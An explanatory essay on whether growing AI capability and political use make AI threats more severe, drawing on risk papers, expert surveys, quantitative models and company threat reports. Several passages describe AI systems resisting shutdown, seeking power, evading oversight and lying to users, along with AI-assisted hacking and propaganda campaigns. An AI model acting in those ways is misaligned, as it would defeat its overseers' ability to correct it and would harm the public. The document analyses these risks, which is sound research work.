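# Do more capable AI systems and their political use make safety threats more severe?

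## What the claim says and how it could be true or false

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause harm and how to prevent it. It covers deliberate misuse, such as fraud or hacking, and harm from systems that behave in ways their developers did not intend. Many researchers, companies and officials in the field hold some version of the claim that AI becomes more dangerous as systems grow more capable and as governments, parties and other powerful actors use them for political ends.

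Capability here means what an AI system can do, as shown by tests or by tasks it has completed in real use. A political end is gaining, keeping or weakening power over a state, a public or a rival, as distinct from making money. Powerful actors are governments, armies, political parties, large companies and well-funded groups that can use AI at scale.

In their textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) state the capability half of the claim without qualification: "more capable AI systems create larger-scale risks". They draw a curve on which risk rises with capability, but the curve isn't based on measurements, and they describe it as only illustrative.

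### More harm per event, or more events

"More severe" can mean that each event does more harm, that harmful events happen more often, or both. Strictly, severity is only the harm an event does if it happens. Expected harm combines severity with likelihood.

Grey and Segerie sort risks by severity. The lowest level covers harms to particular people or places, such as a crash of an autonomous car or a biased hiring system. The AI Incident Database, a public register, holds more than 1,000 cases of harm or near-harm. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but humanity could recover, and existential when humanity could never recover.

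The most severe threats are often those whose likelihood is most disputed. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with advisers from over 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law blog's summary of the review, such systems would have to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown, and experts disagree widely about how likely that is. By contrast, criminals clearly use AI to run scams, but most of these scams do limited damage, and Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or harmful they are.

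It is also easy to mistake a more independent AI for a more harmful one. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, warns against this in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an account of the operations it shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Autonomy made attacks faster, cheaper and more numerous, but a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. So a model that can run a hundred attacks unaided may increase the number of attacks without making each one more harmful.

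### Three meanings of "politically motivated"

"Political use" most often means that people use AI for political ends. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who had Claude write daily material for a local radio station, including pro-Russian and anti-French talking points. The operator also used Claude to draft staff contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. What follows is mainly about this kind of political use.

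An owner can also tune a model to follow a political line. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a hypothetical fact-checking system that corrects most common misconceptions but gives false answers on a few sensitive topics, such as a government's human rights violations. Nobody would have to run a campaign to spread these answers, because users would come to the system with their questions.

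In the remaining sense, a model itself seeks power, which requires no ideology. Hendrycks and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: an agent that has to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Control over money, computers or people could similarly help with many goals. Hendrycks and colleagues call their premises about power-seeking "plausible but not certain", which seems about right.

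These meanings can overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's speculation that a leader such as Vladimir Putin might give AI agents ambitious goals with little supervision. In that case, a person's political use of AI would lead the AI itself to seek power.

Political and commercial motives are also hard to separate. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency whose output changed political sides, apparently depending on who was paying. The agency wanted money and its customers presumably wanted influence. In Kenya, one operator used the same template, word for word, to praise a minister and to advertise shops. The political aim changed the subject of the posts but not the method. These cases suggest that a political motive adds danger only when it brings something further, such as more money, a bigger audience, legal power over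 the victims or a willingness to do unprofitable things.

### How the argument developed

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known early version of the claim. The report has 26 authors, builds on a 2017 workshop at the University of Oxford, and considers technology that already existed or looked plausible within five years. It reasons from six general properties of AI: it can do some tasks more cheaply than people, anyone with enough computing power can run many copies, the software spreads easily, it may come to exceed human ability, it puts distance between attackers and victims, and it has weaknesses of its own. The report predicts three changes from these properties.

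*Existing threats expand.* The main example was spear phishing, in which an attacker studies a victim and writes a personal message to extract money or secrets. This takes skilled labour, so attackers have to choose their victims carefully. If AI does the work, more people can attempt the crime, each can attempt it more often, and people who were once not worth the effort become worth targeting. This is mostly a prediction about the number of attacks.

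*New threats appear.* AI could make some attacks possible that people can't carry out by hand. No team of humans could steer every drone in a large swarm, and few people can imitate a stranger's voice convincingly. Defenders who adopt AI also take on its weaknesses. For example, an attacker might alter a few pixels in the image of a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it.

*The typical character of threats changes.* Attackers used to face a trade-off between careful, targeted attacks, which took a lot of work, and mass attacks, which were crude. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to weaken that trade-off, making effective and finely targeted attacks more common. They also expected attacks to become harder to trace and to exploit flaws in AI systems more often.

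All three predictions were conditional, applying "absent the development of adequate defenses". The authors expected defences to work well where solutions were visible, needed little coordination and suited existing incentives. They thought people would be much harder to protect from manipulation than computers from hacking. They judged the largest harms, such as attacks on facilities that hold weapons of mass destruction, to be the least likely, because the organisations with most to lose would defend themselves first.

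Their category of political security covered threats to a society's ability to discuss public matters truthfully, freely and productively, and to implement just policies legitimately. These threats were surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video. They thought the danger was greatest in authoritarian states, where AI could cut the cost of sifting data that the authorities already collected.

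These were forecasts, made in 2018, when the authors knew of no publicly documented AI-based cyberattack. Anthropic's cases from 2026 provide a partial check, at least for hacking. A lone activist with stolen access keys, a criminal crew and a Russian espionage operator each attacked many victims in campaigns that would previously have needed a team. That fits the prediction that existing threats would expand. Investigators also found that the sophistication of an attack no longer reveals who is behind it, as the prediction about tracing implied. But none of the operations depended on a wholly new technique, so these cases give little support to the idea of new threats. They are a selection of notable cases from one company, and other evidence could change these conclusions.

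Brundage and colleagues left out accidents and races between competitors, which Hendrycks and colleagues included five years later. Hendrycks and colleagues named four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures and "rogue AIs" that escape control. Their paper bears on the present question because it describes how these sources can worsen one another. A company in a race might spend less on security, and someone with bad intentions might then obtain its leaked model. Hurried researchers might mistake general progress for safety work, and so have less time to learn how to control what they build. An arms race could produce more powerful and more autonomous weapons, which would make any later loss of control deadlier.

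Fear of misuse can also create political danger. Hendrycks and colleagues worried that governments, trying to stop terrorists, would adopt intense surveillance and restrict AI to a small trusted group, which could then keep power indefinitely. If so, political rivalry could make AI more dangerous even if none of the rivals meant to cause a disaster. These scenarios were imagined, though, and Hendrycks and colleagues did not estimate how probable they were.

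### The claim as it stands in late 2026

Capability has grown quickly since then. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, reported that AI agents (systems that act with limited human oversight) could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In early 2026 the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, which draws on measurements by the testing organisation METR, estimated that the length of tasks AI can do was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking test. The model had also helped to solve long-standing mathematical problems. It can fill in forms, research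 a question online, analyse scientific data, and build and check a website. In OpenAI's measurements on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Misusers have advanced too. Anthropic found teams of AI agents that broke into several victims' systems at once and worked for hours or days with minimal supervision.

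Anthropic's version of the claim is that risks will increase as models become more capable, "unless AI developers and society's defenders act to make them safer". The claim therefore depends on defence, which includes safeguards (measures by a developer that make a model refuse, block or report harmful use) and the work of security teams, election officials and police. Anthropic found its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, in only one of its misuse cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities. It credits safeguards for the absence of those models from its hacking cases.

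The condition also makes the claim hard to disprove, because if capability rises and harm does not, a supporter can always say that defenders must have acted. A test therefore has to measure defence separately, or compare cases in which it was about the same. The useful quantity is uplift, which is how much more harm an actor can do with AI than without it.

### The threats, and what would count against the claim

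Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from wide adoption across society. Anthropic sorts its cases into seven areas of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities). Grouping cases by the actor's goal works better for a claim about political danger. This grouping excludes scams, and distillation matters because it affects who gets capable models.

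| Threat | What it covers | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Influence operations | Coordinated efforts to shift a public's opinions or behaviour, usually with a hidden source; often with disinformation, meaning false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose | Stronger models persuade no better than weaker ones, or AI campaigns reach and move no more people than older campaigns did |
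| Surveillance and seizures of power | Tracking people in bulk; using AI to take or keep control of a state | Rulers with AI find and silence no more opponents than they did with staff and older software |
| Cyberattacks | Breaking into computer systems to spy, steal or disrupt | Defenders with the same models fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them |
| Weapons and military use | Help with biological, chemical or conventional weapons; AI in armed forces | Materials and practical skill still stop the people whom AI advises |
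| Politically tuned models | Models whose owners make them favour a political line | The slant leaves users' views unchanged |
| Loss of control | People can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests | Control methods improve at least as fast as models do, even among rival states |

Some evidence of this kind already exists. Most of the influence content that Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement, though the company had stopped several of the operations early, so we can't be sure they would have failed. Among the exceptions, the widest reach came through state radio and television, which had audiences before AI arrived. Bengio and colleagues found that AI-written material could change beliefs about as well as human writing in experiments, and that its use for manipulation in the real world was "documented but not yet widespread". If AI only equals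 a human writer, it lets a propagandist produce more messages more cheaply, but each message is no more harmful than before. The same researchers could not tell whether cyberattackers or defenders would benefit more from AI. Those findings predate the models of 2026.

A rising count of incidents would be weaker evidence for the claim than it appears. Brundage and colleagues expected malicious use of AI to grow along with all other use, as it did with electricity and computer networks. If recorded cases and use both double, the danger per user may not have changed. Better detection can also raise the count.

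The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence against the claim. A disaster with a one percent chance each year would probably not occur in any given decade, and nobody could correct the estimate after an existential one. Evidence about the most severe threats has to come from examining the steps that would lead to them, such as whether an actor can get a capable model, how much the model helps, and whether anyone could stop the attempt.

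## Estimating the risk from its separate factors

In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer proposed that the threat a government perceives from a rival equals the rival's estimated capability multiplied by its estimated intent. He had the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. The product is zero if either factor is zero, so under this formula a government perceives no threat from a well-armed ally or an enemy with no weapons.

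The formula is close to the claim about AI, since raising either term increases the effect of the other. But it describes perceived threat. A government can roughly count a rival's missiles, but it has to guess the rival's intentions, and it may base that guess on the missiles. Capability then enters the calculation twice, and the perceived threat can grow while the real one stays the same. People who judge AI threats make this mistake if they take a rival's new model as proof of hostile plans.

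Singer's two terms also leave out much of what determines how much harm occurs, including how many hostile actors there are, how often they attempt attacks and how well their targets defend themselves.

### Four factors in place of two

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, have a fuller version. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply how often someone starts a harmful chain of events, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much harm results. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply this to hacking and split the frequency in two:

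*expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × harm per success*

Singer's "intent" mostly affects the number of actors and attempts, while "capability" mostly affects the chance of success. But capability can also raise the number of attempts, for example when an AI does the work of several people. Intent can also change the harm per success, since an attacker who wants to bring down a government may choose different targets from one who wants a ransom.

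The method is a response to capability thresholds, which AI companies usually use to manage risk. If a model passes a certain test, the company adds certain safeguards. Murray and colleagues object that capability is only a source of risk, so a threshold for capability isn't a threshold for harm. They contrast this with aviation, where the US regulator requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

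The work has six steps. The team first chooses scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. It then models each scenario by dividing the attack into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. Third, it estimates a baseline for all four factors with little or no use of AI, drawing on threat intelligence, past cases and a specialist's review. The team compares all later estimates with this baseline, so the models measure uplift and not just the total danger of hacking.

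The fourth step is to choose indicators of AI capability. The team used scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks. Experts then estimate how each factor, such as the number of groups attempting an attack, would change if an AI could do tasks of a given difficulty. In the last step, a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges and combines them to produce a spread of possible annual losses.

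The expert estimates are the weakest part of this method. Nine cybersecurity experts took part in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see where they disagree and then estimate again, but they covered only one scenario. To cover all nine scenarios, the team used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the scenario the human experts had rated, the simulated experts gave similar probabilities of success. But they often gave much lower estimates of how much AI increases quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage, and their estimates of total risk fell further below the human ones as the tasks became harder. They were also more confident. If the human experts are right, the estimates for the other eight scenarios may understate the danger from very capable AI, but nobody has the data to settle this.

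The best AI systems at the time of the experiments raised the estimated harm above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues also estimated the harm if AI could reliably do every task in both sets, and it rose significantly again. Depending on the scenario, AI added attackers, attempts, successes or damage, and no factor dominated. AI did not consistently help amateurs more than advanced attackers. It helped most with three of the fourteen tactics in the catalogue: getting into a system, running malicious code on it, and disrupting or destroying it.

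Murray and colleagues advise against "making use of the exact numbers for decision-making at this time". They published the numbers so that other experts could say exactly where they disagree. There is little data on harm that AI has caused, so the models are hard to check against events. They can still be shown to be wrong, for example if a model predicts a tenfold rise in losses and actual losses hardly change.

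The results support the modest conclusion that when people, or language models imitating them, think through a cyberattack piece by piece, they usually expect AI to make it worse in more than one way. We can learn less from the results about political motive, because the risk models measure harm as economic damage in dollars. A break-in that exposed a party's private emails might change an election while causing almost no economic damage.

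### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 hostile groups each attempt 5 attacks a year, 5 percent of attacks succeed, and each success does $2 million of harm. That makes 100 attempts, 5 successes and $10 million of expected harm a year.

| What changes | Groups | Attempts each | Success | Harm per success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 5 | 5% | $2m | $10m |
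| Better AI doubles the success rate | 20 | 5 | 10% | $2m | $20m |
| A political conflict brings in ten more groups | 30 | 5 | 5% | $2m | $15m |
| Both | 30 | 5 | 10% | $2m | $30m |
| Both, but defenders cut success to 3% | 30 | 5 | 3% | $2m | $9m |

Better AI alone adds $10 million and the conflict alone adds $5 million, but together they add $20 million. The extra $5 million comes from the ten new groups also having the better tools. In general, if one factor grows by a share *a* and another by a share *b*, their product grows by *a* + *b* + *ab*. The *ab* term expresses the idea that capability and political motive together add more risk than the sum of what each adds alone.

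The bottom row shows how the claim can fail. Capability and the number of hostile groups have both risen, but expected harm is lower than at the start. With 30 groups, this happens whenever defenders hold the success rate below about 3.3 percent. That is hard to do, since they have to cancel the whole gain from AI and then push the rate below its old level.

Harm per success is $2 million in every row, so no attack in the table is more severe than any other in the strict sense. The $30 million row has more attacks. Political motive makes each event worse only if it raises the harm per success, for instance by leading attackers to choose a power station over a shop. If that raised harm to $6 million per success, the bottom row would come to $27 million, and the defenders' success would no longer be enough.

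### Where multiplication misleads

The table changes one factor and holds the rest fixed, but real factors tend to change together. If attacks become easier, more people try them, and skilled attackers probably go after richer targets. Multiplying averages then gives the wrong answer. If half of the 20 groups succeed 9 percent of the time and do $3.5 million of harm per success, while the others succeed 1 percent of the time and do $0.5 million, the averages are still 5 percent and $2 million, but expected harm is $16 million a year instead of $10 million. SaferAI's models use a Bayesian network, a structure that can represent how one factor depends on another, but someone still has to estimate those links from little data.

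Separate threats can also make one another worse. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Bales (2025) considers a world in which AI causes disinformation, cyberattacks, wider access to weapons and concentrated wealth all at once, and together they do much more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. For example, people who no longer trust official statements might ignore a warning about an attack. Bales argues only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study. He assumes that power stays divided among many actors and that change is slow enough for people to follow, and he sets aside the ways AI might help defenders. His argument is a good reason not to estimate threats separately and add them up, but he doesn't estimate how much harm that method would miss.

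Deterrence can keep attempts from rising with capability. In *Deterrence and Perception* (1982), the political scientist Robert Jervis treated deterrence as depending on how much harm an actor can inflict and how likely others think it is to do so. If two rival states both acquire AI that could cripple the other's power grid, each may attempt fewer attacks because it fears retaliation. A calculation that holds attempts fixed would then overstate the danger. But deterrence depends on each side's beliefs, which can be wrong, and it works badly on attackers who can't be identified. Brundage and colleagues expected in 2018 that AI would make attacks harder to trace, which would weaken the threat of punishment just as the attacks became more effective.

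A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $10 billion disaster also has an expected cost of $10 million a year. But about 99 decades in 100 would pass without any loss, and in the remaining one the victims might never recover. Insurers and finance ministers should not treat that risk as equal to a steady run of small break-ins. This is why Murray and colleagues want risk models to estimate, for example, the probability that annual cyber damage will exceed a certain sum. The accuracy of that probability depends on estimates of the extreme cases, where evidence is scarcest.

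Finally, uplift may be small for actors who could already do the harm. An intelligence agency that succeeds in 90 percent of its operations can increase its success rate by at most a ninth, while an amateur group that succeeds in 1 percent could, in principle, increase its rate a hundredfold. So the most powerful political actors may gain less from AI per attack than weak ones do, although they might use it to attack many more targets with the same staff. SaferAI's results showed no consistent advantage for weaker attackers, so this isn't a general rule, but a powerful state's use of AI is not by itself evidence of extra harm.

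### What 272 experts believe

Where nobody can measure the factors, researchers sometimes ask experts to estimate the outcome directly. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, another Delphi study, with 272 specialists from 37 countries. The study ran in three anonymous rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the specialists finished all three.

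The study covered 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons and AI systems with harmful aims. They came from an existing classification that had condensed 1,725 documented risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was in the period to 2030. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable intangible loss, such as a global collapse of democracy.

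They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the descriptions short, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
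|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |

The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals for the panel's average. They show how much the average might change with a different set of experts, and they are much narrower than the uncertainty about the events themselves.

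The study has no separate estimate for deliberate disinformation, which it grouped with mass surveillance, censorship and propaganda. That category was not among the five with the highest average severity. With mitigations, its chance of catastrophe was between 5 and 10 percent, since every risk stayed above 5 percent and this was not one of the five that stayed above 10. About 22 percent of the panel named it among their three greatest concerns, compared with 27 percent for weapons and cyberattacks and 24 percent for power centralisation. A separate category, "false or misleading information", had a 12.8 percent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, defines that category as covering errors that AI systems produce inadvertently, not deliberate disinformation.

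The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over a five-year period under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues describe these numbers as a summary of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". An insurer can work out how often houses burn down by counting past fires, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to count.

The panel's estimates may also be too high, because its members were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and they were rating the dangers they worked on. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting did. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, but the gap is partly due to their stricter definitions of catastrophe, in one case 800 million deaths instead of one million.

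The $100 billion threshold adds another difficulty. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars. An expert who added up AI's share of ordinary crime over five years could therefore reach "catastrophe" without imagining any one disaster. That expert would have put their points in the same box as one who pictured a single, very severe attack on a national power grid.

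The probabilities also cannot be added together, and they do not show that some catastrophe is nearly certain. The panel did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and the same event could count under several headings. The study is also not fully independent of SaferAI's work, because Malcolm Murray, who led that work, is one of the study's many authors.

The study does not directly test the claim about capability and politics. The panel considered the two scenarios with and without new defences, but nobody asked them to compare weaker models with stronger ones, or commercial motives with political ones. They expected modest measures to remove more than half of the danger from competition, a little over two fifths of the danger from weapons and cyberattacks, and slightly less than two fifths of the danger from power centralisation. One expert thought power centralisation especially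 persistent because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to profit from it. The differences between these reductions may partly reflect where the risks started, since higher risks have more room to fall.

### Whether capability sets the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, object to the assumption that better models soon bring correspondingly larger effects. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast capabilities improve. In medicine, their main example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They treat such bottlenecks as a starting point for asking whether institutions could test drugs faster without losing what the trials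 protect.

The argument grew out of *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which had enormous effects without behaving like a new species.

The objection is strong when applied to political threats. A ministry that buys a surveillance model still needs cameras, usable records and officers who act on the alerts, and a party that uses AI to produce constant propaganda still needs an audience. If these needs are what limit the harm, a model's test scores will predict political harm badly, and it would be more useful to look at budgets, staff and control over institutions.

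But bottlenecks don't slow everyone equally. A hospital has to satisfy regulators before it adopts a new tool, but a criminal gang doesn't. Anthropic's misuse cases from 2026 included a lone activist who attacked many victims. If small attackers can adopt AI in a week and public bodies need years, slow organisational change makes the danger greater, at least for a while. This makes Kapoor and colleagues' argument less reassuring, though it doesn't refute them, and they themselves want institutions to reform.

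Another reply is that capable enough AI would remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this view to many heads of AI companies and to some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing capability growth. Many such forecasts depend on AI automating AI research, with each generation of models helping to build a better one. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously but see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote.

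If the gap lasts, we should expect greater capability to raise the success of cyberattacks sooner than that of political manipulation. A hacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked, so AI can practise and improve at it, but it is much harder to tell whether a campaign has won over a country. The test with research papers covers only current systems, though, and the next ones could give a different result.

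The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the bottlenecks exist. The magazine Prospect contrasted the essay with the views of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who considers the goals of AI systems unknowable and dangerous, and who has described cases in which systems seemed to lie to their users. The possibility of such lying is a more serious difficulty for the essay, because human procedures do little to slow a system that can deceive the people who run them. Such a system would still need access to money, computers or weapons, and how quickly it was given that access would again depend on the organisations involved.

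Reform has its own dangers. The consultant Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, broadly agrees with Kapoor and colleagues but concedes that organisations in a hurry can break controls they later wish they had kept. In politics, losing such controls could do serious harm. Requiring a warrant slows down police who want to use AI well, but also a government that wants to use it against its opponents.

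### Adaptation as a way to lower the product

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected part of the defence against AI risks. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already worked out a framework for it in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they have spread. Training staff to recognise a fraudulent email therefore counts as adaptation, unlike a filter that makes a model refuse a request.

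They doubt that controls on models will be enough, because the cost of building a model of a given ability keeps falling. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Some developers release models without safeguards, and small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from any model they can download. Controls also block good uses, since a model that refuses to discuss viruses in order to hinder terrorists also hinders medical students.

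Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, which correspond quite well to SaferAI's factors. Avoidance reduces the number of actors and attempts. For example, a company can hide its employees' contact details from attackers, and a state can make election interference a crime. Defence reduces the chance of success. Staff training can do this for phishing, as can public awareness campaigns and tools that show where a video came from for elections. Remedy reduces the harm once an attack has worked. A company might keep false documents among its real ones to mislead a thief, and a country might investigate a manipulated election openly or, in an extreme case, rerun it.

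Because the factors multiply, moderate measures can combine to have a large effect. In the invented case with 30 groups, expected harm falls from $30 million to $9 million if avoidance cuts attempts from 5 to 4 per group, defence cuts the success rate from 10 to 6 percent, and remedy cuts the harm per successful attack from $2 million to $1.25 million. Defence alone would have to cut the success rate to 3 percent to achieve the same result, as in the bottom row of the table.

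Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and don't claim that any particular one works. To support the general idea of adaptation, they cite pedestrian accidents in the United Kingdom, which rose and then fell, partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. But adaptation is itself a kind of organisational change. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that such change is slow, defences will also arrive slowly, and AI capabilities could stay ahead of them for years.

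Political motive creates a harder problem when the government is the threat. Most measures to protect elections need courts, police or election officials who are willing to act against the person responsible. Unlike a foreign propagandist, a ruler who is using AI to stay in power can often dismiss those officials. The ruler might also use a law against election interference to jail opponents, or use a system that checks whether social media accounts belong to real people to help the police find out who wrote what.

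## Finding out who uses AI for political ends, and which models they can get

Nobody keeps a register of political uses of AI. Most of what the public knows about them comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe accounts they have banned. When someone plans a propaganda campaign with Claude or ChatGPT, the company has a record of the requests. It can search these records for suspicious patterns, sometimes before the campaign has reached anyone. Social media platforms usually notice a campaign only once its posts are circulating.

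### How the companies build their cases

Anthropic's account of the misuse it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 covers seven areas of harm, from hacking to the copying of its models. The actors include suspected state-sponsored groups, state propaganda institutions, spyware companies, criminals and politically motivated individuals. Some investigations began with Anthropic's own detection systems. Others began with a tip, as in the Central African case, where it came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. The investigators can't directly see what a campaign does outside Claude, so they rely on public posts, press reports and data from other companies.

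In its hacking cases, Anthropic tries to judge uplift by speed, scale and depth, meaning roughly how fast an attacker works, how many targets they can handle and how far they get into each. One French-speaking activist, for example, tracked 42 targets connected with European politics and got inside at least 14. To measure uplift, we would need to know how many the same activist could have broken into without AI. Anthropic's investigators have to estimate that from what they know about how many people such work used to take, so their assessment of uplift is an informed judgement.

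Anthropic rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content confined to a single community on a single platform) to six. The scale measures how far a campaign spread, but not how many minds it changed or how much of the spread was due to AI.

OpenAI uses the same scale but publishes more often, usually on fewer cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an operation that was exposed by its use of AI, although AI played only a minor part in it. The investigation began with social media posts that users in Russia had generated with ChatGPT, which promoted a supposed research institute in Israel. The investigators then checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. ChatGPT had written none of the site's articles.

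Google and Microsoft can draw on more than their own chatbot records. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of its Gemini models and other companies' tools, and describes attackers moving from simple prompts to teams of AI agents. The May edition lists its sources as Gemini, Google's own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that investigates break-ins. Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026) covers July 2025 to June 2026 and uses data from the systems Microsoft protects. Microsoft (2026) puts this data at more than 165 trillion security signals a day.

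| Company | Latest report | Main evidence | What is hard to see from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2026 | Claude accounts, tips, public posts | What happens after a campaign leaves Claude |
| OpenAI | October 2026 | ChatGPT accounts, public posts and websites | Work done with other companies' models |
| Google | November 2026 | Break-ins, Gemini accounts, its own research | Campaigns that involve neither a break-in nor Gemini |
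| Microsoft | October 2026 | Signals from protected computers and email | Which AI model an attacker used, if any |

### More use or better detection

The published cases have become more numerous and more serious. In May 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* described five campaigns, none of which scored above two on the Breakout Scale. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns and rated one of them at five. That was the first campaign OpenAI had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Anthropic described one influence network in its first threat report and nine influence cases in its latest.

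These comparisons are weaker than they look because both companies choose which cases to publish and may have become better at finding them. The score of five also reflects much human work. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that people in Latin America did much of the campaign's published research without knowing that they worked for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior.

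Microsoft has a count of AI-generated content from hostile states that doesn't depend on banned accounts. The company found more than 200 pieces in July 2025, over four times as many as in July 2024 and over ten times as many as in July 2023 (Zhou, 2025, in *Microsoft*). The United States had its presidential election in 2024, so the American electoral calendar doesn't explain the 2025 rise. The Bangladeshi news agency UNB gives the increase since 2024 as "more than double", which is consistent with a fourfold rise but leaves its size unclear. One month from each year is also a small sample, and Microsoft's analysts can only count what they recognise as AI-generated.

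Some evidence also comes from outside the companies. In October 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) cited people familiar with US intelligence who said all three countries were using AI tools for disinformation. It was not clear whether they were already using those methods against the American midterm elections. The sources were anonymous, and their view may partly depend on the companies' own findings.

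Political use has very probably grown along with other uses of AI. To show whether it has grown faster, a company would have to use the same detection methods each year and publish the share of its accounts that it bans for political misuse, a figure that case studies can't provide.

### What the cases leave out

Anthropic warns that its cases are the most notable and novel ones it found and "aren't typical misuse". We therefore can't use them to estimate what share of misusers are states or how often campaigns succeed. They also leave out the misusers Anthropic didn't catch, who may be more careful than those it did catch.

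The companies also attribute operations themselves, on evidence of varying strength. All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed who was behind the Central African operation, but Anthropic could not confirm who had paid for the French advertising agency's fake news sites. Governments may dispute such findings. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that Beijing rejected a US intelligence advisory accusing six Chinese firms of copying American models, a charge similar to Anthropic's own.

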